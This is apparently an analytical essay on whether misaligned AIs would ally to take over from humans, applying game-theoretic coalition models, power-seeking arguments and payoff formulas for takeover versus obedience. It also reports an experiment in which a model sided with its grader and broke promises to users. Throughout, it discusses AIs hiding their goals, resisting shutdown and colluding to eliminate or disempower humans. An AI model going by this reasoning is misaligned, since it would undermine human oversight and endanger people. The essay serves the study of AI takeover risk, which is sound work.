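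The AIs might also do better than a coin toss by dividing the universe. If half of the resources would give each AI 80 per cent of what it wants, both would prefer a division to an even chance of getting everything. That seems plausible for AIs whose first data centres matter more than their millionth. An AI that wants as many protein structures as possible, and values each new one as much as the last, would have less reason to divide the resources, but it would still want to avoid wasting them on a war. The first commenter expected the waste to be tiny compared with the galaxy at stake. If so, the prospect of a later war would also do little to deter the AIs from an alliance.

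### Whether most goals give a reason to seek power

All these payoffs are based on the assumption that complete control is the best outcome for each AI. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that instrumental convergence doesn't justify this kind of assumption. He distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, world domination might help an AI achieve its goals, but trying to achieve it might not be rational.

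To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options, such as taking over the world or doing some gardening.

Gallow does find three biases when there are more options or a series of decisions. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later. As an example of the second bias, Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change its desires, after which it will certainly choose a. There are three possible results: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

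The bias towards later choices can favour options that risk Sia's survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so with random desires Sia is more likely to play, even though it may die. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology, and calls the convergence thesis "mostly false". He adds that even where a bias makes an action more likely, the action may still be unlikely.

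Premise 2 can therefore rely on a weak common interest in avoiding retraining, but not on a general interest in seizing computers. Even the interest in avoiding retraining is controversial. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An AI might still want to preserve them, but that desire would have to come from its training or its particular goals.

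Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He also considers an agent with random goals, and defines one position as more powerful than another if the agent can bring about a wider range of results from it. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If a position widens the agent's options in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it.

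The results differ mainly because Tarsney and Gallow make different assumptions about what an AI can care about. In Tarsney's model, an AI can reach the same final outcome by different routes and cares only about the outcome. Gallow thinks a realistic model should let the AI care about the route as well. For example, an AI that calculates digits of pi might not want to interrupt its work to disempower humanity, even if it could return to the work with more computers. Tarsney accepts that if AIs can have such preferences, we can't be certain that an AI would seek power. But he suggests that if we know nothing about its goals, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so AIs could still tend to seek power overall.

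Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one option lets an AI rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the rest equally likely. An AI that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first option, but an AI that only wants to bring one about should take the second, because the first gives it just an 11 per cent chance.

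Joining an alliance often brings both gains and losses. The protein AI escapes the risk of human shutdown and gains some computers, but it gives up things it could have done alone and takes on obligations to its partner. Tarsney thinks that convergence is most informative when an AI has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. In a complex world where even the most powerful have no such chance, he expects it to be relatively little help in predicting what AIs will do. The alliance argument is about a multipolar world, where no AI could get that much power alone. Its defenders can answer that a joint takeover would change this, especially if the AIs planned to let a coin toss decide who got everything. An agreement that guaranteed each AI half of the world would be further from Tarsney's case of absolute or nearly absolute power.

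David Thorstad asks for even stronger evidence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claims that power would help many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the last claim is enough for a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An AI might also have scruples, which would increase C, the downside to the AI of the steps required, in the formula for joining an alliance.

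Thorstad thinks language models understand human values too well to develop the crude goals found in older examples of misalignment. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the moral objection, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do if its training had rewarded it for ignoring such objections.

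The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne find the point about degree somewhat persuasive. AIs might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. Similarly, a state can seek power without destroying every competitor, and it may give at least a little weight to the welfare of people in other countries. But takeover, as defined here, doesn't require extinction. An AI that cared slightly about people might refuse to kill them and still be willing to end their control over the world's resources.

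Gallow's and Tarsney's results are also limited by their use of random goals. Developers don't choose goals at random, and neither Gallow nor Tarsney claims that training does. Training AIs on long projects that need a lot of resources could produce goals that favour power much more than Gallow's random sample does, while training them to finish small tasks and stop could produce goals that favour it less.

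### AIs that want little

Some AIs would gain almost nothing from a takeover. In one of Gallow's examples, an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and taking over the world would only delay the delivery.

A larger goal can also be easy to satisfy. Suppose the protein AI's only goal is to catalogue 10,000 structures, and it has a 95 per cent chance of finishing under human control. The extra resources from a takeover could raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points. If a failed takeover would end the project, any attempt with more than a 5 per cent chance of failure would make the AI worse off.

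How far ahead the AI looks also matters. Denis Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that receives a reward r in each period until humans shut it down. The chance of shutdown in each period is s. The AI can instead take over immediately at a cost C, miss one period's reward, and then collect r forever. Its discount factor, γ, is the weight it gives to a reward one period away compared with the same reward now. Taking over is worth

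γr / (1 − γ) − C

and obeying is worth

r / (1 − γ(1 − s)).

Suppose the reward r is 1 per period and the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per period. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 values obedience at about 50 and takeover at 99 minus any losses from taking over. It gains from takeover if those losses are less than about 49 periods of reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, obedience is worth about 9.2 and takeover at most 9, so the AI should obey even if taking over involves no losses.

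Short-sightedness doesn't guarantee obedience. If the chance of shutdown rises to 5 per cent, obedience is worth only about 6.9 to the second AI, and an easy takeover becomes attractive. Threatening to switch AIs off to keep them under control could therefore give some of them a reason to rebel that they didn't have before.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI's reward per period stays the same afterwards. The AI gains because humans can no longer shut it down, a benefit several AIs could share. His formal results cover only one AI, and he leaves open whether two misaligned AIs would cooperate or compete. But in his model, the value of a joint takeover depends heavily on how the AIs divide resources. If the far-sighted AI had to give its partner half of its computers, and this halved its reward, the takeover would be worth 49.5 before costs, slightly less than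 obeying.

An AI that is easy to satisfy might still want to avoid shutdown. Tarsney observes that an agent who is happy with most outcomes will particularly want protection against the few worst ones. Such an AI would be an undemanding ally, since it wouldn't argue over how to divide computing resources. Humans could also satisfy it easily, for example by credibly promising not to delete it.

### What current models seem to want

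Recent research on models' goals has focused on the pursuit of reward, a much narrower goal than control of the world. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

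To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, further trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

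The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed much less.

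The result is a problem for Thorstad's more optimistic argument because understanding what people want was not enough to make the late version comply. It sometimes acted against its developers' wishes while acknowledging in its reasoning that it was doing so.

The result's implications for premise 2 are less clear. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model whose goal is approval itself from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, perhaps by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their method doesn't show which kind a model is. A model whose only goal was a high score on its current task would have little use for a share of the world in ten years, but one protecting a long-term goal could have a good reason to join an alliance and to behave well until the alliance was ready.

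Not every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The results could differ because of the models, the amount of training or the kinds of task.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help explain such differences. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified model of training to argue that more varied tasks make reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can help with almost any task, while a habit specific to coding exercises helps only with those. If training is varied enough in this model, reward-seeking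 can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

If future AIs did want reward for its own sake and over a long period, their interests might be easier to combine than those of the protein AI and the trading AI. Each would want control of its own grader, and one AI's perfect score wouldn't lower another's. They would have to divide only the computers and electricity needed to keep the scores coming and protect them from interference. How much they would compete for these depends on whether modest protection would satisfy them or each would keep trying to make its reward a little safer.

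## Coalitions of three and who is left out

The commenter who counted humans as a third contender for the universe in effect objected to premise 3, that an alliance without humans is the AIs' best stable option. Two AIs and humanity can form three different pairs, and two of those pairs include humans.

Sociologists, political scientists and economists have all studied conflicts between three parties. One can apply their theories here by giving each party a number for its power, meaning whatever would count in a conflict, such as computers, weapons and money. Suppose the trading AI has 5, the protein AI has 4 and humans have 2, so that any two together are stronger than the third. Nobody could measure power so exactly, but numbers make it easier to see which differences between the parties matter.

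### The weakest party as a cheap partner

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of coalitions in groups of three. He assumed that a stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to, that each member prefers controlling two others to one and one to none, and that a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. He also assumed that a strong member that tries to force a weak one into a bad coalition will provoke a better coalition against itself.

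Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, turned this into mathematics by counting how many others each member controls. A member of a winning coalition controls everyone outside it and any weaker partner inside it. If the two AIs combine, the trading AI controls both the protein AI and humans, while the protein AI controls only humans. If the protein AI combines with humans instead, it controls both of the others. Humans control one other party if they join either AI, and nobody if they are left out. For a group like this, Caplow predicted a coalition that includes the weakest member, so humans would ally with one of the AIs and the two AIs would not ally with each other.

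The political scientist William Riker reached a similar idea by different reasoning in 1962. According to his size principle, in situations like a constant-sum game, people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". The prize is fixed, so an unnecessary partner would reduce what is left for the others. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*, describes Riker's example of 101 players split into two loyal blocs of 48 and five independents. Each bloc needs three independents to reach a majority of 51, so both have a reason to bid for players who have almost no strength of their own.

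Any two of three parties form a majority by headcount, and the same reasoning works for power. Suppose the members of a winning coalition divide everything in proportion to their power.

| Coalition | Combined power | Trading AI's share | Protein AI's share | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein AI and humans | 6 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Trading AI and humans | 7 | 71% | 0 | 29% |
| The two AIs | 9 | 56% | 44% | 0 |

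Each AI does better with humans than with the other AI, because humans would ask for less. The protein AI and humans are each other's first choice, and together they form the smallest winning coalition.

Riker's principle is weaker than it looks. Damiani notes that the argument for it is mostly verbal and falls short of a proof. Russell Hardin concluded in *Hollow Victory* that it is valid only for a very restricted class of games. Riker thought that people who lack information will build larger coalitions than they need. A coalition with a power of 6 would face an opponent with 5, so an AI that wasn't sure of its estimates might prefer to be on the side with 9 against 2, even if it had to accept a smaller share.

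Being an undemanding partner also does humans little good if their ally destroys them afterwards. In Caplow's theory, the weakest member joins a coalition in which its partner controls it. Weak players did gain an advantage over strong ones in laboratory tests of his theory where coalitions could not be broken. But if the protein AI defeated its rival with human help, it would be twice as strong as humans, its only remaining partner.

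### Why a game of pure division has no stable split

Suppose everyone can make binding deals, and any two parties can seize a prize of 100 and divide it as they like. The AIs might agree to take 50 each. Humans would get nothing, so they could offer the protein AI 60 and keep 40. That would leave the trading AI with nothing, so it could offer humans 50, and the bidding would go on.

No division can end it. In a stable division, each pair would need to have at least 100 between them, since otherwise they could leave and take 100 for themselves. If the three shares are x, y and z, then

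(x + y) + (y + z) + (x + z) ≥ 300

which means that x + y + z is at least 150. But there is only 100 to share. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members, and in this game the core is empty.

The commenter's objection is right about this game. Wanting a larger share gives the AIs no more reason to choose each other than to choose humans, and humans with a power of 2 have as strong a bargaining position as an AI with 5. The same result counts against a plan to keep one AI as a permanent ally, because the AI left out could always offer that ally a better deal.

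Small changes in which coalitions can win make a large difference to how the prize is divided. If the two AIs could win together but neither could win with human help, the core would contain every division in which the AIs share the whole prize and humans get nothing. If instead the trading AI could win with either partner, while the protein AI and humans together would lose, the core would contain only the outcome in which the trading AI takes all 100. The other two would undercut each other until they offered their help for nothing. Humans get a good share only if some AI needs them and can't easily replace them.

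### A model without binding promises

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied what happens when nobody can make a binding promise, as in a junta, where no court can protect a member from former partners. AIs with different goals would have the same problem if no authority stood above them and they had no other way to guarantee a deal.

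In the model, each player has a fixed amount of power. A coalition wins if it has more than a set fraction, at least one half, of the power of everyone still in the game, and it then eliminates everyone else. A smaller coalition among the survivors may now have enough power to eliminate the others, and this continues until nobody wants to go further. The remaining players divide the prize in proportion to their power. Players can foresee the later rounds but cannot commit in advance to behave differently in them.

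The test for a self-enforcing coalition starts with the smallest groups. One player alone passes, because there is nobody left to betray. A larger group passes unless it contains a smaller group that passes the test and has more than the required fraction of the larger group's power. Requiring the smaller group to pass rules out betrayals that sensible players would refuse to join because some of the traitors would be betrayed next. The winning coalition that passes the test with the least total power ends up ruling, since that gives its members the largest shares. If no coalition smaller than the full group qualifies, everyone stays.

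With powers of 5, 4 and 2 and a threshold of one half, a coalition needs more than 5.5 of the total of 11. Every pair has enough, but no pair is self-enforcing. If the two AIs eliminated humans, the trading AI would have 5 of the remaining 9 and would then eliminate the protein AI. The protein AI foresees this and refuses to join. Humans refuse to ally with either AI because it would have more than half of the pair's power and would then eliminate them. All three therefore survive, with about 45 per cent of the prize going to the trading AI, 36 per cent to the protein AI and 18 per cent to humans.

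Neither AI cares about humans in this example. The protein AI would get 44 per cent by helping to eliminate them if it could trust its partner afterwards, and it leaves them alone only because it can't.

Changing one number at a time shows how easily the result can change.

| Humans | Protein AI | Trading AI | Threshold | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 50% | All three |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 60% | The two AIs |
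| 2 | 5 | 5 | 50% | The two AIs |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 50% | The trading AI |

If the threshold is 60 per cent, the trading AI would need more than 5.4 to eliminate the protein AI after a joint victory, but it has only 5. The two AIs can therefore trust each other, and they eliminate humans. The protein AI and humans can no longer win together, because they need more than 6.6 and have only 6. The trading AI and humans can still win together, but humans couldn't trust the trading AI afterwards.

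In a junta, the threshold might come from a voting rule, but for AIs it could represent how much stronger than its victim an attacker has to be. At 60 per cent, the attacker must be more than one and a half times as strong, which might be the case if computers were easier to defend than to seize. The AIs' alliance is self-enforcing at any threshold from about 56 per cent upward. Above about 82 per cent, the two AIs together could no longer defeat humans, and premise 1 would fail. Moderately better defences would therefore help the AIs to trust each other, and only very good defences would keep humans safe from both.

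Two AIs with power of exactly 5 each can trust each other even when the threshold is one half, because neither has more than half of their combined power. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin exclude ties like this from their main analysis. If one AI had 5.01 instead, it would turn on the other as soon as it could, and humans would be safe again. Anyone's safety is unlikely to depend on a difference of 0.01, which no AI could measure reliably and which would hardly affect who won a war.

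With humans at 0.5, the trading AI has more than half of the total and needs no partner.

### Humans as a counterweight

In the case where all three survive, the protein AI needs humans as a counterweight to the trading AI. While humans exist, the trading AI might face a combined power of 6 instead of the protein AI's 4 alone. Humans can serve as a counterweight only if their power is greater than the gap between the two AIs, which here is 1.

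Humans could fall below that level without losing any power. If both AIs tripled their power, to 15 and 12, while humans stayed at 2, the gap between the AIs would be 3, and the trading AI would be stronger than the other AI and humans combined. To keep their protection, humans would need their power to grow as fast as that gap.

Humans could also lose their value to the weaker AI if the AIs made peace. With equal strength, strong defences or a binding treaty, the weaker AI would no longer feel threatened by the stronger one and would have no reason to keep humans around. The jointly designed successor in *AI 2027* is a treaty of this kind. Measures that would seem reassuring to someone worried about a war between AIs could therefore make an alliance against humans more likely.

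The effect of binding promises depends on who can make them.

| Who can make binding promises | Result with powers of 5, 4 and 2 and a threshold of one half |
|---|---|
| Nobody | All three survive |
| Only the AIs, with each other | The AIs eliminate humans |
| Everyone | Any pair might form, and no division is stable |

Premise 3 depends heavily on premise 4. If only the AIs can make reliable agreements with each other, their alliance is the only reliable one, which is the worst case for humans. If nobody can make reliable agreements, the AIs' mutual distrust protects humans. If everybody can, humans are as useful a partner as either AI.

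Even if humans survive in this model, they keep only 18 per cent of the prize, and the AIs have the rest. That might already count as a takeover, since humans may not control the world's main decisions with that share of power.

### When the stronger side might lose

Mattias and Tigran Polborn changed the assumption that the stronger side always wins. In the model of Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, attackers with combined power a defeat defenders with combined power d with probability

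aᵏ / (aᵏ + dᵏ)

where k measures how reliably strength decides a fight. If k is 1, a side with 60 per cent of the power wins 60 per cent of the time. As k rises, upsets become rarer. When k is above 1 and only two players are left, the stronger one always gains by attacking, so every player knows that a victorious alliance will end in another fight.

Some alliances form anyway. With the same powers of 5, 4 and 2, and k equal to 2, the AIs together would defeat humans about 95 per cent of the time. The protein AI would then have a 39 per cent chance of defeating the trading AI, so its overall chance of ending up with everything is about 37.2 per cent. This is slightly more than its 36.4 per cent share under peace, so it joins the alliance even though it expects its partner to turn on it and expects to lose in the end. The trading AI gains much more, going from 45 to 58 per cent.

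Humans can't make a competing offer. Their chance of being the last survivor would be about 12 per cent if they joined the protein AI against the trading AI, and about 10 per cent if they joined the trading AI instead. Both are worse than their 18 per cent share under peace. The protein AI would much rather fight alongside humans, but humans would have to be desperate to agree. Of the three possible pacts, only the one between the AIs would benefit both members.

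An alliance can be worth joining without being self-enforcing, as in the earlier case of a war after the takeover. But the protein AI gains very little here. If k is 3, its chance of final victory falls to 33.5 per cent and it prefers peace to the alliance.

Humans wouldn't necessarily be safe in a world where strength decided fights more reliably. Polborn and Polborn show that if k is high enough, the middle player gains by attacking the strongest without anyone else's agreement. The weakest player would have preferred peace, but once the attack begins it joins the attacker, because otherwise it would probably have to face the strongest player alone. With k equal to 8, humans would be on the side that probably wins the first fight, as Caplow and Riker would have expected, but they would end up with everything only 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for the protein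 AI.

Polborn and Polborn find that lasting peace between three players is rare in their model. It requires large differences in power and a k that is neither too low nor too high. Their measure of stability is also generous, because a player who decides against attacking expects everyone else to remain peaceful. A player who feared an attack would have more reason to strike early.

Weak players can be worse off when war is more destructive. In one of Polborn and Polborn's examples, the three players have 10, 40 and 50 per cent of the power. Each battle destroys part of the prize, and evenly matched battles destroy much more than easy victories. The player with 50 attacks the player with 10, while the player with 40 stands aside. The two survivors then stay at peace, because fighting each other would destroy too much of the prize. This deterrent protects the player with 40, so it doesn't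 need the weakest player as an ally.

Polborn and Polborn compare their model with the Second Roman Triumvirate. Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three, in 36 BC, and Mark Antony did not intervene. Antony's decision looks like a mistake in hindsight, because Octavian later defeated him too, but this did not help Lepidus. Humans could likewise lose everything because an AI wrongly believed that it would be safe without them.

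### Taking resources without eliminating the owner

In these models of juntas, the losers disappear and the winners' relative strength stays the same. Real attackers can take part of what someone owns, which can make them stronger. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) studies games in which any coalition can rob a less powerful one with certainty and without losing anything. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth.

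In this version, nobody robs anybody when one AI holds 50 and the other AI and humans hold 25 each. The larger AI could take the humans' 25 if the other AI stayed out, but it would then have 75 and could take the other AI's 25 too. The other AI therefore sides with humans, and their combined 50 is enough to prevent the robbery. Jordan calls such an arrangement an "endogenous balance of power", because it comes from the players' own interests without any outside authority.

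If the holdings are 5, 4 and 2, the AIs can take everything humans own and give most of it to the weaker AI, an option that Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model rules out. If the protein AI gets 1.5 and the trading AI gets 0.5, each ends up with 5.5. Both have gained, and neither can rob the other. The protein AI no longer has to refuse the alliance, because the split removes the difference in power that made joining dangerous.

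This works only if humans own at least as much as the gap between the AIs. In the model of juntas, humans were useful as a counterweight because they had more than that gap. If power can change hands, the AIs could use the same resources to secure peace with each other.

Humans could also join the trading AI in robbing the protein AI of 1.25. The trading AI would then have 5.5 and the other two 2.75 each, which is the stable pattern of one half and two quarters. Humans and the protein AI could do the same to the trading AI. Each AI would end up with 5.5 whether it allied with the other AI or with humans, so the commenter's objection applies again. Nothing in the model makes an alliance between the two AIs more likely than the other two pairings.

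The balance is also delicate because it requires exact halves and quarters. Humans and AIs would probably differ in how much power they had apart from their wealth. According to *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, when three players differ in this way and power is a linear function, stable divisions that leave all three with something exist only in special cases.

### More than two AIs

An alliance of every AI against humans might be much larger than it needed to be. Riker thought that oversized coalitions tend to shrink. One of his examples was American politics after the War of 1812, when the Democratic-Republican Party had almost no opposition left. Nearly everyone claimed to belong to the coalition that Andrew Jackson led when he became president in 1829. In Riker's account, Jackson drove some members out because each member gains little from a victory that everyone shares. A group of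 20 AIs might likewise prefer to win without some of its members.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model works for any number of players. The results below are for humans and three AIs, with a threshold of one half and no binding promises.

| Humans | AIs | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 5 and 8 | Humans and the AIs with 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 4, 7 and 10 | The three AIs |
| 3 | 7, 11 and 20 | Everyone |

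In the first row, the AIs with 4 and 5 could join either humans or the AI with 8. Both groups of three would win and be self-enforcing. But the AI with 4 would get 36 per cent in the coalition with humans and only 24 per cent in the other, and the AI with 5 would also get more alongside humans. So humans survive, because they take a smaller share than the strongest AI would, and the strongest AI loses. Taking a small share does protect the weakest party here, because its two partners keep each other in check.

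The second row is closer to the alliance argument. The AIs with 4 and 7 have 11 together, enough to restrain the AI with 10. Each of the three is safe as long as the other two exist, so the three can eliminate humans without a treaty. A third AI can be the counterweight that only humans could be when there were two AIs, which makes a world with several strong AIs more dangerous in one respect than a world with two.

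Polborn and Polborn give the powers in the last row as an example of a stable group of four. The three weaker players together have 21 of the total 41, so they could eliminate the strongest. But the player with 11 would then have more than half of the remaining power, so the other two don't join. Any smaller coalition that included the player with 20 would leave that player in charge.

Having more AIs does not consistently help or harm humans here. A seemingly minor change in power levels, from 4, 5 and 8 to 4, 7 and 10, reverses who survives. Anyone planning around such a balance would need to know each AI's power very accurately and expect it to change.

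If some of the AIs could make binding promises, the losers might include other AIs. In the first row, the AIs with 5 and 8 could bind themselves to act as one. They would then have 13 out of a total of 19, enough to eliminate both humans and the AI with 4 if that AI couldn't get into the agreement.

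## Power and threat as reasons for an alliance

In models of self-enforcing coalitions, players differ only in power, so a strong player is dangerous whatever it wants. Political scientists who study alliances between states disagree about whether this is realistic, and their theories differ on when two AIs would have reason to ally against humans.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

In Kenneth Waltz's 1979 version of balance-of-power theory, states combine against the strongest state. They put security first because no authority stands above them. States that are free to choose join the weaker of two coalitions because "it is the stronger side that threatens them". The weaker side also values new members more. Waltz adds that the coalition must become strong enough to discourage an attack.

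In the earlier example, the trading AI has a power of 5, the protein AI 4 and humans 2. The protein AI should therefore side with humans, as long as humans are strong enough for their help to matter.

Stephen Walt (1988) argues in *Testing theories of alliance formation* that power only partly explains why states form alliances. In his balance-of-threat theory, states ally against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. The threat a state poses depends on its aggregate power, how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem to others. If two states are equally powerful, the one that seems more aggressive is more likely to provoke an alliance against it.

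Walt uses the theory to explain why the alliances against Germany in both world wars were so large. After the United States joined the First World War and Russia left it, Germany's and Austria's opponents had 51.7 per cent of world industrial production, an advantage of more than two to one. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to one. According to Walt, these countries opposed Germany because its aggression made it more dangerous than its stronger enemies. If states simply opposed the strongest side, some of them would have helped Germany.

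Walt also found that his theory explained the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan better than a theory based on power alone. But it is easier to decide which state seemed most threatening after alliances form than before. Walt accepts that threats are difficult to measure, though he says the same about power.

Bandwagoning is the opposite of balancing. Waltz uses the word for joining the stronger side, while Walt uses it for siding with the source of a threat. Walt thinks states usually balance, especially if they are strong enough to make a difference, can find allies and don't yet know who will win.

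A state can also pass the buck by leaving others to resist the threat. Schweller (1994) points out in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that this can look the same as bandwagoning. The Soviet Union might have made its pact with Nazi Germany to divert an attack or to leave Britain and France to deal with Germany. Similarly, an obedient AI might be siding with humans or waiting for another AI to take the risk of opposing them.

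### How the larger threat changes

Walt's four factors offer a way to compare the dangers that humans and the trading AI pose to the protein AI, though proximity needs some adjustment. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* explains that a state's ability to project power diminishes with distance. Distance matters less to software, so the closest equivalent to proximity is probably access to the machines that an AI runs on.

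| What makes a party threatening | While humans control the data centres | When power is roughly even | Once humans are far weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Humans | Neither clearly | Trading AI |
| Access to the protein AI's machines | Humans | Depends on who holds the buildings | Trading AI |
| Ability to attack | Humans | Either | Trading AI |
| Perceived intentions | Humans, if they would retrain it | Uncertain | Uncertain |

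*Each cell gives the party that looks more dangerous to the protein AI.*

Humans are the larger threat to the protein AI while they control the data centres, because they can switch it off or retrain it. They may mean no harm by this, but the AI would lose everything it wants. The trading AI can do little to the protein AI at this point except report it.

But an alliance would have almost no chance of winning. If humans have a power of 20, the AIs' combined 9 is too little to deter or defeat them. A 5 per cent chance of success, for instance, would be far below the 20 per cent the protein AI needed in the earlier example. Two of the conditions Walt thinks favour balancing are also missing, because the AI is too weak to make a difference and the outcome is hardly in doubt. On his theory, we should expect the AI to give in.

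In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that an AI less powerful than humans would have reason to hide its goals until it could achieve them. They also expect a deal between humans and a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI could take over. Good behaviour while an AI is weaker than humans would therefore be weak evidence about what it would do later. An AI that expected humans to replace it soon might try to take over earlier, despite poor odds.

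Now suppose that humans and the trading AI each have a power of 5 and the protein AI has 4. Any two could defeat the third. Under balance-of-power theory, the protein AI has no reason to oppose one of its equal rivals rather than the other. But Walt thinks a state choosing between equally powerful allies will join the one it considers less dangerous, so the protein AI's choice would depend mostly on its rivals' intentions. Humans might still want to retrain the protein AI, while the trading AI might want to take its computers. If humans made a believable promise to leave the protein AI alone, they could be the safer ally.

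The protein AI might instead help whichever side offers it the most. Schweller calls a state that does this a kingmaker. Humans could play the same role between the two AIs.

Once humans are far weaker, the protein AI should, under both theories, worry more about the trading AI than about humans. The trading AI can attack the protein AI's machines and may want to use them itself, while humans can do little to either system. The protein AI would have good reason to protect humans if they were still a useful counterweight to the trading AI. If they weren't, it might submit to the trading AI. If the trading AI then attacked humans, the protein AI might go along with it out of fear.

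An AI tends to have less reason to fear humans as it becomes more able to defeat them. Fear therefore supports the alliance argument best during the transition, when humans can still shut down many AIs but might lose a war against several of them. How dangerous this period would be depends partly on its length, and it might be short if the AIs' power grew very quickly.

### Joining the likely winner for gain

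States also join alliances for gain. Schweller objects that Walt studied only states that faced a serious outside threat, and so left out those that joined a stronger side because they wanted something, which Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit. He argues that this is the usual motive for bandwagoning, whereas states balance to protect what they have. Italy, for example, declared war on France in 1940 mainly for gain, not for security from Germany. Stalin entered the war against Japan in 1945 more for gains that others had fought for than to make the Soviet Union safer.

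He accuses Waltz of taking the viewpoint of satisfied states, which mainly want to keep their position. Many misaligned AIs might not be satisfied. If the protein AI always wants more computers, it could join an attack on weak humans to get a share of their computers, even if humans were no danger to it. This makes the alliance argument more plausible in a world where humans have lost most of their power. An AI that wanted only 10,000 protein structures would be closer to a satisfied state.

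But the same motive can help humans while they are winning. If humans controlled the data centres and rewarded AIs for exposing plots, an opportunistic AI could benefit from siding with them. It would stay loyal only while humans could offer more than the plotters and seemed likely to win.

An AI might also want to be on the winning side simply because losing is dangerous. Schweller gives the example of the Italians in the War of the Spanish Succession, who had little attachment to either the French or the Austrian dynasty. They joined the Austrian side after it won a battle at Chiari. If AIs behaved similarly, early successes against humans by a small group of AIs could bring in others that had taken no part in the planning. A visible early defeat could have the opposite effect.

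It is less clear why the stronger AI would let others join for profit. Schweller describes some bandwagoning as "predatory buck-passing", in which a state free-rides on another's attack to collect unearned spoils. If the trading AI could defeat humans alone, it would have no reason to reward an ally that arrived late. It might still reward the protein AI for not defending humans, or for not attacking while the trading AI was busy. That would be closer to a non-aggression pact than a joint takeover, although humans might lose just as much.

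### Whether weak humans would be worth attacking

Humans could be more dangerous to an AI than their current power suggests because they could build new AIs. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of competition between superintelligences, the first sufficiently powerful AI has reason to attack every other potential superintelligence as soon as it can, before they can stop its plans. A few humans with a working data centre could create another rival. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that eliminating humans would guarantee that they never threatened an AI again.

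Humans could also give an existing AI their money, knowledge or computers. But this would make humans a danger mainly to the trading AI, because the protein AI might want their help.

Humans' ability to build AIs doesn't necessarily make them a larger threat than another AI. The trading AI could also build new systems, perhaps faster. The protein AI would therefore have a similar reason to attack the trading AI, unless humans were much easier to stop. Taking away humans' most advanced computers might also be enough to stop them. That could still end human control, but it would not require killing people, and a single powerful AI might do it without an ally.

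Matthew Barnett argues that human weakness would make humans easy to defeat, but would also mean that AIs gained little safety from defeating them. He compares the opposite view to the idea that Jeff Bezos should steal from a minimum-wage worker because the worker threatens his power. Barnett expects that AIs could become much richer than humans by selling their labour, without having to overthrow anyone.

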